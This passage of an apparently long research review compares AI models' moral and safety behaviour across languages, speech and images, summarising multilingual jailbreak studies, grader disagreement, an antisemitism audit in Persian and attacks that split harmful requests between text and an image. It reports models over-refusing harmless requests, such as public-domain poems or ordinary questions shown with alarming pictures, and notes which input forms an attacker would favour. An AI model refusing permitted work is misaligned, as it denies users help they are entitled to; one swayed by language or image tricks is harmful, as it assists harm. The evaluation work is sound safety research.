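Piper reached a much less alarming conclusion in October 2025. She wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, paid people to translate them from English into five other languages, and put each one to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 three times per language. Most of the answers were very similar. In one question, a woman said her husband had hit her during an argument, and every chatbot told her in every language that it wasn't her fault. In another, a parent said they didn't "believe in" their son being gay, and ChatGPT urged openness in Arabic and Chinese as well as in English.

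Piper did find exceptions. DeepSeek encouraged an English speaker who wanted to attend a protest, but reliably tried to talk a Chinese speaker out of it. ChatGPT's Chinese answer about what children should learn began with good manners, while its English answer began with tolerance. This second difference may not be cultural, since DeepSeek's Chinese answers consistently put tolerance first. Piper warns against explaining random variation by culture too quickly, and the warning seems right.

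Several things could reconcile her results with the others. Many of her questions concerned gender, violence and homosexuality, and Labat and colleagues also found uniform answers on gender and same-sex parents. She saw more variation with open questions than when she asked whether the chatbot agreed with a statement. A model's agreement can go from lukewarm to enthusiastic without changing its answer to a yes-or-no question.

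Models' numerical ratings of social topics can change with language. In a March 2026 test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, 20 times in each of four languages. In Arabic, they generally gave homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower scores, and gave religion higher ones. Their scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed less. Not all of the test's results look like adaptation to speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly everything between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused to answer in all 20 runs.

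Three repetitions are also too few to detect a moderate shift. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 90 percent of the time in English and 60 percent in Hindi. If a researcher asks three times in each language and takes the majority answer, the result will be "agree" in both languages about 63 percent of the time. Large differences would still show up, so Piper's results are good evidence that chatbots don't adopt a different worldview in each language, but weaker evidence that language makes no difference.

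The last possible explanation is the language in which models reason. Piper noticed in a chat window that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in English about questions in other languages and then translated its answer. She suggests that this would explain the uniformity if other chatbots do the same, and that older models may have varied more because they reasoned in the user's language. Li and colleagues' results also suggest this, subject to the doubts about their instructions. Training can change the language of reasoning. Lee and colleagues, who want models to reason within the user's culture, report that their training increased reasoning in the user's language by 62 points on average. A developer who did this to make a model more culturally sensitive might also make its verdicts less uniform.

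### Whether the variation serves anyone

Anthropic says that Claude's values vary in ways "we didn't deliberately choose", but that alone doesn't make the variation bad. Nobody deliberately chose most of a language's rules of politeness, and a model is better for having absorbed them. Some of Claude's warmth in Hindi may be of this kind.

The case that variation serves speakers is much weaker for moral verdicts. Changing the language of a prompt changes a model's answers about as much as naming a nationality does, but moves them far less toward that country's values. Models also agree least with speakers of the languages they handle worst. Both findings would be expected if most of the variation were accidental, and neither would be expected if models had learned to respect their users' norms. However, most of the comparisons with national surveys used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer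 models might do better.

A model that matches the average opinion of a language's speakers may still not serve them well. If it became less accepting of homosexuality in Arabic, for example, it would match average opinion among Arabic speakers better, but it might give worse advice to a parent whose son has just come out.

Asking the speakers would be a better test than comparing averages. A researcher could collect requests for feedback in Hindi and prepare two replies to each, one written by the model in Hindi and one written by the model in English, then put into natural Hindi by a good translator. Hindi speakers would compare the replies without knowing which was which. Because people tend to like praise, the researcher should also check what readers understood from each reply, such as whether they noticed the main weakness in their business plan. If readers preferred the Hindi original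 and understood the weakness just as well, the variation between languages would be of some benefit to them.

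## Whether protection against harmful requests holds in every language

Some Hindi speakers may prefer a warmer answer about a business plan, but cultural preference wouldn't explain weaker protection against violence and fraud. Early tests suggested that speakers of smaller languages were getting weaker protection. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* cites several of these tests, including *Low-resource languages jailbreak GPT-4*, a 2023 paper by Yong, Menghini and Bach. Larger tests by Deng and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues also found that safeguards were often weaker outside English. In 2024, Shen and colleagues reported that alignment training often helps more in languages with plenty of text. Researchers came to expect models to be less safe in languages with less training text.

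The newer data in the same paper, from a team at Stanford, don't fit that expectation well. The team tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek with 315 prompts, nearly all meant as harmful requests, in ten languages. They ran most models at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations, and repeated every prompt ten times, collecting 1.9 million responses. English had the highest failure rate in 22 of the 61 configurations.

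### Separating the causes of a failure

A raw failure rate doesn't show whether the model was careless, the prompts were hard or the translation was bad. The Stanford team separated these causes with a method from educational testing, where examiners have a similar problem. A pupil may get a question wrong because she knows too little, because the question is hard for everyone, or because it became harder when someone translated it into her language. The team's formula for the chance of a safe response is

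P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into 50 percent.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How robust the model is in general |
| δ | How much more or less robust that model is in this language |
| β | How difficult the prompt is in English |
| γ | How much difficulty the language adds to every prompt |
| τ | The extra gap for this one prompt in this one language |
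| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

For English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. If a model has a θ of 1 and a prompt has a β of −0.5 and an α of 2, the brackets contain 1.5 in English. Multiplying by α gives 3, which corresponds to a 95 percent chance of a safe response. If the model is 0.2 less robust in Swahili and the language adds 0.3 to the difficulty, the brackets contain 1 and the chance falls to 88 percent. If the prompt also has a τ of 1 in Swahili, the brackets contain zero and the chance falls to 50 percent.

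The responses alone can't determine all these numbers, because adding 0.1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.1 from every Swahili τ would give exactly the same predictions. The team therefore picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages, set their τ close to zero, and assumed that most other values of τ were small too. The individual gaps depend on such choices. When the team replaced English with other reference languages, two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared only about 55 entries on average. But the number of configurations that were weakest in English stayed between 19 and 22.

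Including τ improved the predictions. Given one safe and one unsafe response that it had not been fitted to, the full model gave the safe one a higher probability 94 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent without τ. So a model's average safety and a language's average difficulty don't capture some effects of particular prompts in particular languages.

### Models that fail more often in English

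The 22 configurations are all 16 versions of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five versions of Claude. OpenAI's models were closer to the older expectation and often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. The team published a detailed comparison of English with three low-resource languages for Grok.

| Language | Unsafe responses from Grok |
|---|---|
| English | 22.0% |
| Javanese | 15.4% |
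| Swahili | 14.7% |
| Bengali | 12.3% |

Most of the difference comes from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which failed 35.4 percent of the time in English and 18.8 percent in Bengali. The reasoning versions failed 10.0 percent of the time in English and 6.8 percent in Bengali. DeepSeek's reversal matters less in practice because only about 3 percent of its responses across all ten languages were unsafe.

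Grok might have looked safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the requests. The researchers had another model search for signs of this and found them in about 2 percent of responses in the three low-resource languages. After they removed those responses, English was still 6 to 10 points worse. However, the check counted every refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so a model that recognised one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest would have passed.

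The study also had no separate set of harmless requests, which would have shown whether Grok was refusing more of everything in Bengali. A language model rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online. Refusing that request counts as safe in this study, although it helps nobody. Some of the weakness in English may therefore be ordinary helpfulness, but probably not all of it. The researchers read 300 prompts and responses from configurations that did worst in English, and found that these configurations complied in detail in English but refused briefly in the low-resource languages.

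Repeating the analysis on a second set of prompts again gave 22 configurations that did worst in English, this time out of 53, but the second list has eight more OpenAI configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. Reversals therefore seem common, but which models show them depends partly on the prompts. Most of the models were small, cheap ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger models may behave differently.

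The older expectation is still partly true. In Javanese, 44 percent of prompts were harder than in English even after the team allowed for the language's overall effect, and in Swahili 34 percent were. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17 and 27 percent. Models were also more likely in low-resource languages to refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another. If a prompt gets an unsafe response one time in ten, a test that tries it only once has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem.

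### How much is mistranslation?

Translation quality explains only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, but some of the largest gaps come from mistranslations. In the Bengali version of one prompt, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", so a model that explained how to do it would not be answering a harmful request. In another, a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling them medicine. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems or worse in 106 of them, even though the test's creators had described the translations as the work of native speakers.

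The car prompt also weakens the evidence for one of the study's broader conclusions. The team found the largest gaps in categories such as theft and weapons, and suggests that models carry physical concepts from one language to another less well than abstract ones. The car prompt, in seven languages, accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Among the 100 largest, the average gap is 4.0 for theft, 2.7 for weapons and 2.2 for discrimination. Without the car prompt, the average for theft drops to about 2.1, close to that for discrimination.

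Some gaps in protection between languages remain even when the translation is good. Native speakers examined 30 prompts that had perfect translations and very large gaps, and they saw a cultural mismatch in 12 of them. One prompt asked for a politician's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Because there were so few examples, the researchers call culture a plausible contributor rather than a confirmed cause.

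### The institutes' joint test

Government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union ran a smaller test that relied much more on human judgment. The results appear in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise: Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier by its subtitle. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, and published the scores under the labels A and B so that readers can't tell which model is which. People who knew each language judged whether a response was acceptable, meaning it was relevant and didn't enable harm.

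On average, 85.1 percent of model A's responses and 73.7 percent of model B's were acceptable. Every language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English. Results were weakest for prompts that try to talk a model out of its instructions. Only about half the responses to these prompts were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. Japanese and Korean have far more text available than Kiswahili, so the amount of text can't fully explain the weak results. On privacy, English scored lower than other languages, about 8 points below the best of them for model A and 14 points below for model B.

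Vij and colleagues also compared the human verdicts with those of a language model acting as an automatic grader.

| Language | Responses on which the human and automatic graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The automatic grader and the human graders disagreed most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The automatic grader often accepted these responses, and the human graders did not. If people accept 75 percent of the Japanese responses and every disagreement is of this kind, the automatic grader will accept about 94 percent. An error that large could completely hide a gap between two languages.

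This matters for the Stanford results because GPT-5.2 graded nearly all of them. Two of the researchers checked 300 of its verdicts, and one agreed with 93 percent and the other with 97 percent. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average agreement was 0.96 in English but only about 0.73 in Chinese and Bengali, though each language had only 30 responses. The failure rate for a sample of GPT-4o mini's responses also rose from 6.6 to 9.7 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 regraded them. Neither problem is big enough to erase a ten-point gap like Grok's, but either could create or hide a gap of two or three points.

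The institutes' test also has weaknesses, since it based its results on one run per language, used few annotators, and tested two models that newer ones have since overtaken. The Cantonese part covered only privacy and intellectual property. In those areas, responses acceptable only in English were no more common than responses acceptable only in Cantonese.

### What developers publish

AI companies have the newest models and the most test results, but outsiders see only what those companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model as developers access it directly, without added instructions, and the second is for claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions.

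| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% / 99.53% | 0% / 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% / 98.54% | 0.09% / 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% / 99.20% | 0.59% / 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% / 99.54% | 0.01% / 0.59% |

These are averages over all seven languages, and the card doesn't break them down by language. If each language had the same number of prompts, an average of 94.67 percent could mean that Fable 5.1 did equally well in all seven, or that it scored 100 percent in six and about 63 percent in the seventh. With the website's average of 99.53 percent, no language could be below about 96.7 percent. The over-refusal rate of zero means that, without added instructions, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless request in any of the seven languages. But the card doesn't show whether Korean speakers are as well protected as English speakers.

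Anthropic attributes Fable 5.1's lower score without instructions mostly to questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then add related practical detail, much like the responses that divided the institutes' graders. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the responses it marked as failures discouraged drug use. It also ran these tests without some of the safeguards that protect the public versions. None of the seven languages is among the low-resource ones in the Stanford study, so the results don't show how the model behaves in Swahili or Javanese. They also predate Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

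OpenAI likewise included multiple languages when it tested GPT-5 for disallowed content, and it used language models as graders. The institutes' experience with Japanese is a reason to check how often those graders agree with people in each language. Developers would help most by publishing a table that shows, for each language, both kinds of error, the number of prompts, and how often automatic and human graders agree.

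### Antisemitism in Persian and English

Most of these tests cover crime and weapons, but protection can also fail when a question contains a slur or a conspiracy theory. In March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about Iran and the war, in both English and Persian. ADL's *Lost in Translation* concludes that all four named and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian.

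One question was whether recent American behaviour toward Iran had been "Jewlike". Gemini's English answers called the word antisemitic, while its Persian answers rarely did and mostly discussed national interests. Another was whether Donald Trump was a puppet for the Jews. Grok answered in English that there was no credible evidence of this. One of its Persian answers was that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense", which suggests he might be one in a looser sense.

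The ADL distinguishes such gaps in interpretation from gaps in knowledge. When asked whether Americans were dying for Israel, Gemini mentioned American casualties in English, but in Persian it described a hypothetical future war. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones.

The ADL suggests that the gaps in interpretation come from the training text. The Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common insult, so a model has probably seen it many times with few objections, whereas English has far more writing that explains why such language is antisemitic. In the earlier example, by contrast, the model doesn't recognise the ethnic nickname.

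The evidence is weaker than the ADL's firm conclusion suggests. Its report gives examples and themes but doesn't say how often each model failed. It describes eight questions, each asked ten times per model in each language, which would make 640 responses, not the 800 it reports. The analysts also read the Persian answers in Gemini's English translation, and a native speaker checked only 20 of them. Translation could have blurred some of the wording, but it can't explain the 300 missing links or the treatment of a current war as hypothetical.

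### Gaps that no position would defend

Advocates of uniformity would object to nearly all these differences. People who want a model's values to follow its users' norms can't defend Grok's record either, because nobody supposes that English speakers want more help with theft than Bengali speakers do. People who want a fixed core of values would want that core to cover most of these dangerous requests. Neither of these last two groups has any reason to defend a warning followed by harmful detail, a Persian answer that misses a war, or a refusal to help someone protect her credit card.

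Some differences between languages are harmless. Vij and colleagues found that refusals in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi avoided a blunt no, which would be impolite. This needs no fixing as long as the user can tell that the model has refused. Other differences should depend on the user's location instead of the language. One of the institutes' prompts was meant to test copyright protection, but the Canadian team judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's works expired in 2016. A model that refuses to reproduce *The Waste Land* for a reader in Toronto is therefore overcautious, whether she asks in Cantonese or English.

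It is harder to decide how a model should respond to the word "Jewlike". Some Persian speakers may feel lectured if a chatbot objects to a common expression, and the ADL acknowledges that it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. But the ADL also reports that Persian speakers understand the word as derogatory, and the people it insults include Persian-speaking Jews. A model could answer the question about American policy and add one sentence saying that the word demeans Jews. This would reflect how Persian speakers understand the word, so even someone who thinks an AI's values should vary by language could accept it.

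## Whether moral and safety behaviour holds across text, speech and images

Most tests that compare a model's behaviour across languages use typed text. But a user can also speak a request or send a picture of it, and a model that treats English and Swahili alike may still treat typed and spoken English differently. People's answers also depend on the channel, even in their native language.

### Hearing a question and reading it

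Geipel and Keysar (2022), in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, ran five experiments with 1,243 people. In the first, 89 Americans read 15 trivia questions and heard 15 others. A third of the questions contained a mistake, such as asking how many animals Moses took on the ark. People noticed 53 percent of the mistakes when reading and 43 percent when listening. On the questions without mistakes, they did equally well in both channels (81 and 80 percent). The difference in noticing mistakes came from the people who listened first. Those who read first noticed about as many in either channel, perhaps because reading had made them more careful.

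The next experiments used riddles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in? The answer is second, though many people say first. In Chicago, people solved 35 percent of such riddles when they read them and 25 percent when they heard them. In Beijing, Mandarin speakers scored 15 points lower on tricky problems than on straightforward ones when they read them, and 26 points lower when they heard them.

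Readers may do better than listeners partly because they can go back over a sentence. In the fourth experiment, some people read each riddle one phrase at a time and couldn't go back. They solved 47 percent, compared with 37 percent for listeners and 54 percent for people who saw the whole text. Rereading may therefore account for 7 of the 17 points between ordinary readers and listeners. Geipel and Keysar attribute the rest to how we learn language, since children pick up speech without effort but need years of teaching to read. A simpler possibility is that both groups of readers set their own pace and listeners didn't.

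All these problems have right answers. For moral dilemmas, Susanne Brouwer found that listeners were more willing than readers to push the man off the footbridge. Greene's theory suggests they should be less willing if listening favours intuition. Brouwer's *The interplay between language proficiency, modality and emotion in the Foreign-Language Effect* describes two studies of Dutch people who spoke English well. The first, already mentioned, found that language affected listeners' answers but not readers'. However, only the readers could reread each story, so the two groups weren't really comparable.

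In the second study, 154 people each heard three dilemmas and read three different ones, a sentence or two at a time. They approved of the proposed action 55 percent of the time when listening and 34 percent when reading. Some of this large gap may come from differences between the dilemmas each person heard and read. On personal dilemmas, approval was 37 percent in Dutch and 52 percent in English, and this effect of language didn't depend on whether people listened or read.

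Brouwer suggests that clicking through the text tired people more than listening did and left them less able to weigh outcomes. But people who clicked through the text still did better on the riddles than listeners, which is hard to explain if they were more tired. Brouwer also calls the utilitarian answers "more rational", which would mean that listening makes people worse at riddles but more rational about sacrificing a life. These results don't conflict if accepting a sacrifice isn't a sign of careful thought, and the research on foreign languages already gave reasons to doubt that it is.

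This evidence matters for how a model delivers its answer, though it doesn't tell a developer which verdict the model should give. According to *Language modality influences risk perception* (2023), people judge innovations more favourably when they hear about them than when they read about them. Listeners may also miss mistakes in a chatbot's advice that they would have noticed in writing. A spoken reply could therefore leave a user less well informed than the same words on a page, and a voice assistant might need to repeat a warning that a written answer gives once.

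### The same content or new evidence

A photograph of a typed request contains the same words as the request, so nothing in the request explains why a model would act on one and decline the other. But changing the channel often adds information, and then a different answer may be right.

Suppose the daughter photographs a handwritten note asking for the letter to her father's doctor. The model should respond as it would if she had typed the request. But if the photograph also shows her father's hospital wristband, with the name of an Auckland hospital on it, then it reveals where he is, which the choice of English or Chinese could not. The model's answer should take his location into account.

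Sometimes the added information changes what the model should agree to do. A man asks whether he can use two cleaning products together, and only his photograph shows that one contains bleach and the other ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. Someone else asks, "Who is this, and where does she live?" That question is harmless without a picture because nobody could answer it, but it may be a request for help with stalking if it comes with a photograph of a stranger on a train.

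A voice always suggests an age and an accent, and a transcript has spelling and punctuation that a recording lacks. To test the change of form alone, a researcher can have several people record the same request and average the results. She can also type out what a voice reveals, which is Hare's method of stating the relevant difference in both versions. Suppose she asks a model how to light a barbecue with lighter fluid. In the typed versions the user states his age, and in the spoken ones only his voice suggests it. The table gives invented figures for how often the model tells him to fetch an adult.

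| | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| The user is 40 | 2% | 3% |
| The user is eight | 90% | 10% |

The first row shows that speech by itself makes almost no difference. In the second row, the model acts on a child's age when he types it but mostly ignores it when it is audible in his voice. Making the model more cautious about all speech would be the wrong fix, because it would annoy the 40-year-old and the model still wouldn't distinguish him from the child.

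The table also shows a danger in demanding invariance without saying what should stay fixed. A developer could train a model to answer every recording exactly as it answers the transcript. The model would then be consistent, but it would have learned to ignore the child's voice, which suggests his age when the transcript doesn't. A voice assistant that gives the model only a transcript has the same limitation.

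On the other hand, a model that guesses ages from voices will sometimes mistake a grown woman for a child and refuse to tell her how to light her barbecue. As with guesses based on language, it is often better to ask, which takes only a few seconds.

### A picture of the words

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. For each of 472 harmful requests, they combined three typed messages with eight image conditions, making about 11,300 tests per model. The typed message was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. The image conditions included no image, a blank one, an ordinary photograph, a picture of the harm and a picture of the harmful words. GPT-4o judged whether each reply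 was a refusal.

Averaging the ten models' published rates gives the following picture.

| Typed message | Image | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | None | 92.6% |
| Harmful request | Blank | 92.5% |
| Harmful request | Ordinary photograph | 95.0% |
| Harmful request | Picture of the harm | 90.9% |
| Neutral instruction | Picture of the harmful words | 87.5% |
| Neutral instruction | Picture of the harm | 65.3% |

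A blank image adds nothing to the request, so it is the purest test of invariance in this study. It changed the refusal rate by a tenth of a point on average because increases in some models offset decreases in others. The rate rose from 85.6 to 95.6 percent in Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model, and from 94.5 to 98.2 percent in Gemma 4 31B. It fell from 79.2 to 71.8 percent in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and from 90.7 to 85.2 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the other six models, it changed by no more than 1.5 points.

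Li and colleagues single out Qwen3-VL-2B as a model that becomes stricter whenever an image is present. Gemma 4 31B also refused more often with every kind of image than with none, though the increase was smaller. An attacker would try text alone on these two models and an image on GLM.

The fifth row of the table comes closest to comparing typed words with a picture of the same words. The average refusal rate was 5 points lower when the harmful words were in the picture, but three models accounted for most of the difference.

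| Model | Words typed | Words in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% |

In the other seven, the two rates were within five points of each other, and Gemma refused more often when the words were in the picture.

Two features of the test probably exaggerate the fall in refusals. The researchers chose requests that models refused reliably as typed text, so refusals were likely to fall somewhat in any other condition. If a teacher picks the pupils who did best on Monday's test, they will tend to do worse on Tuesday's even if nothing has changed. The neutral instruction also asks for detailed steps, which the original request might not, so the two conditions differ in content as well as form. A cleaner test would put the whole request in the picture and type only "Please answer this."

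The published rates also give only a lower bound on the flip rate, which is 7.4 percent for GLM with a blank image, and don't include a noise floor.

### Requests split between words and a picture

A user can also split a harmful request between text and an image. For instance, the text might ask how to make the object in the image, and the image shows a bomb. The harmful request is clear only when the two are read together.

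In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection models lose in this way. They used 972 unsafe requests from a public collection. Each request comes in two versions, one in text alone and one that combines text with an image.

| Model | Refused as text | Refused as text and image | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 |
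| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 |

The first four models, which are open, refused 58 percent of the text requests and 26 percent of the others, so they lost more than half of their refusals. The average fall is 31.6 percentage points, which means at least 31.6 percent of their verdicts must have changed. Random variation in the replies can't explain this, because it would flip verdicts in both directions and leave the totals about the same.

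GPT-5.4-mini failed to refuse 17 percent of the requests when they were text only and 43 percent when they included an image. Some of these replies may still be harmless, so the figures may overstate an attacker's success rate, but an attacker would clearly do better with images.

One objection is that the picture versions may be milder or harder to understand. In the first of two checks on this, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. Their answers were yes for 97 and 98 percent of the unsafe pairs. If those judgements are right, mismatched pairs could account for about 3 of the 32 points. But two requests can have the same intent even when one is much more explicit, and a model might reasonably be more cautious about the explicit one.

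The second check covered replies to picture requests that the open models hadn't refused. GPT-5.4-mini classified each reply as addressing the harmful request, partly addressing it or being off topic. On average, 92 percent at least partly addressed it, so the models had usually understood the request. This is good evidence that they could read the pictures, but weaker evidence that they recognised the harm, because a model can explain how to make the object in an image without considering what it is for.

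The second check also seems to cover only some of the replies. LLaVA-NeXT failed to refuse about 930 requests, but its published percentages of 25, 68.75 and 6.25 match 4, 11 and 1 replies out of 16. The other models' percentages fit samples of about 80 to 120. If the samples were this small, the check still supports the general conclusion, but the figures for LLaVA-NeXT are very weak evidence.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, partly on requests from the same collection, so its results give a rough idea of which changes matter most. In the study by Li and colleagues, the model's refusal rate fell by 12 points when the harmful words were in a picture and by 29 points when the picture showed the harm itself. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, it fell by 32 points when requests combined text and an image. The exact requests and the judging differed, but the model seems to handle words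 in a picture fairly well and to do worse when it has to work out from the picture what the user is asking for.

### Spoken requests

Smart glasses can film what the wearer sees while she asks questions aloud. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested models for this use with 2,902 harmful queries, each paired with a few seconds of video from the wearer's point of view. The researchers gave nine models every query both as text and as synthetic speech.

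This comparison measured whether the models understood the harm, not whether they refused. Each model had to identify what the user wanted to do, who could be hurt, how, and with what result. GPT-4.1 compared these answers with a reference. A model was counted as understanding a query if it identified the action and scored at least three out of five for the harm. Three people also marked a sample of replies, and GPT-4.1 agreed with their majority about 89 percent of the time, with equal weight given to the replies people accepted and those they rejected.

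Eight of the nine models scored lower on understanding when the query was spoken. The average drop was 3.5 points, and the two weakest models account for most of it. VITA-1.5 fell from 26.0 to 13.7 percent and Baichuan 1.5 from 27.5 to 19.9. The two strongest, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, fell by 1.6 and 1.4 points, which could be chance. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B improved by 3.6 points.

Part of VITA's problem was recognising speech. It identified the requested action in 49 percent of typed queries but only 34 percent of spoken ones. A model can't judge a request it hasn't understood, so researchers should have it transcribe the spoken requests before they compare its judgements of spoken and typed ones.

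Han and colleagues found that, across all the models, those that understood the harm in a spoken query refused it 50 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent when they didn't. If that 26-point difference is the effect of understanding, a drop of 3.5 points in understanding would lower refusals by about 0.9 points. Even VITA's drop of 12.3 points would lower them by only 3.2. This comparison can't rule out that speech also weakens refusals in models that understand the harm.

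A model can identify the harm in a request and still help with it. When a user wanted to record someone secretly, Gemini 3 Flash identified the victim and the harm to her privacy, but still suggested hiding the camera among the potted plants.

A model's safety can also depend on whether it replies in text or speech. Given the same spoken queries, Baichuan gave unsafe answers 66.2 percent of the time in text and 72.9 percent in speech. For the other five models that could reply in both, the difference was less than one percentage point.

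### When the answer ought to change

A model should respond to relevant evidence in a picture or voice, but the results on this are also discouraging. Li and colleagues tested ten models on typed requests that were already harmful. Nine refused less often when the request came with a picture of the harm than when it came with an ordinary photograph, and the tenth refused equally often. The harmful picture should, if anything, have made the request's purpose clearer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.9 percent of the requests with the ordinary photograph and 76.9 percent with the harmful picture. In about half of the cases where the harmful picture turned a refusal into compliance, the model mentioned the picture before helping.

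Harmful pictures also made models refuse unrelated, harmless questions. On average, the ten models refused these questions 2.6 percent of the time with no image, 18 percent with a picture of the harm, and 29 percent with a picture of harmful words. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 60 percent of them when the picture showed harmful words. The picture might justify a brief comment, but a user who asks an ordinary question should still get an answer. Tests that use only harmful requests would miss this over-refusal.

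Han and colleagues put the same 290 harmful queries to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in five synthetic voices, two of them children's. The share of unsafe answers was between 68 and 72 percent for every voice. The girl's voice got unsafe answers 0.2 percentage points more often than the women's voices, and the boy's got them 2.8 points less often than the man's. Either difference could be due to chance. For queries in which users might hurt themselves, both children's voices got unsafe answers 80.6 percent of the time, about the same as the adults' voices.

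Han and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't reliably adapt to signs that a user is vulnerable. That seems right for this model, but these queries are a poor test of whether it should treat children differently. It should refuse most of them from anyone, so the main failure is that it answered adults about 70 percent of the time. A model that refused every query from every voice would show the same lack of difference, and that would be acceptable. Requests like the one about the barbecue would be more informative, because an adult should get an answer and a small child shouldn't. The experiment also didn't check whether the model could tell that the speaker was a child.

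A consistency score means little until somebody has decided which changes in the test ought to matter. A child's voice is a relevant difference, unlike a blank image, so it would be misleading to summarise Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's results as "invariant across voices" and those of the stricter image models as "not invariant across channels", which would make Qwen's results sound better.

### Testing moral verdicts

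These three studies of models measure how often models refuse requests and how well they recognise harm. None of them tests models on questions where reasonable people disagree, such as whether to push the man off the footbridge. A model that refuses requests for weapons equally often in every channel might still give different advice about a family quarrel when the question is spoken rather than typed.

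Brouwer's six dilemmas already exist in matched written and spoken versions, so a researcher could give them to a model. She would want to add more, since results from six stories may not hold for others. She could present each story as typed text, as a picture of that text and as recordings in several voices, and have the model transcribe it before giving a verdict. To detect a rise in approval of one story from 45 percent in one channel to 55 percent in another, she would need about 390 replies in each.

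The daughter's letter would be a good addition because it lets the researcher separate the effect of a request's form from the effect of the evidence it carries. The researcher would send the typed request, a picture of it and a recording in a calm voice. The model should make the same decision and give the same facts about what patients want each time. The researcher would then send a recording in which the daughter is crying, and a typed version with the words "I can't stop crying" added. If the model drafts the letter for the crying recording but not for the typed version, the daughter's distress alone can't explain the difference. If it responds the same way to both, but differently to the calm request, the channel has made no difference and the question is whether her distress should. A gentler tone seems justified. It is much less clear that her tears should make the model more willing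 to help keep the diagnosis from her father, since they aren't evidence of what he would want.

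## Where the differences arise in a model, and what training can remove

When the daughter gets one answer in English and another in Chinese, or one when she types and another when she speaks, a developer who wants to remove the difference needs to know whether it arises as the model reads the request or later. If the model misread the Chinese, it needs more training on Chinese text. If it read both versions correctly and still answered differently, more Chinese text may not help.

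### From words to shared concepts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A stack of layers adjusts these numbers one layer at a time, and the last layer determines the next token of the reply.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, looked for the layers where different languages meet. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the text. They then used a second network to break the activations into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. If p is the share of a feature's activity that comes from a given language, the feature's score is

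H = −Σ p log p / log 5, summed over the five languages.

A feature scores 1 if it responds equally in all five languages, 0.43 if it responds equally in two, and 0 if it responds in only one. In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. The models apparently turned each language's words into largely shared concepts and then back into words. A model trained without any English showed the same pattern.

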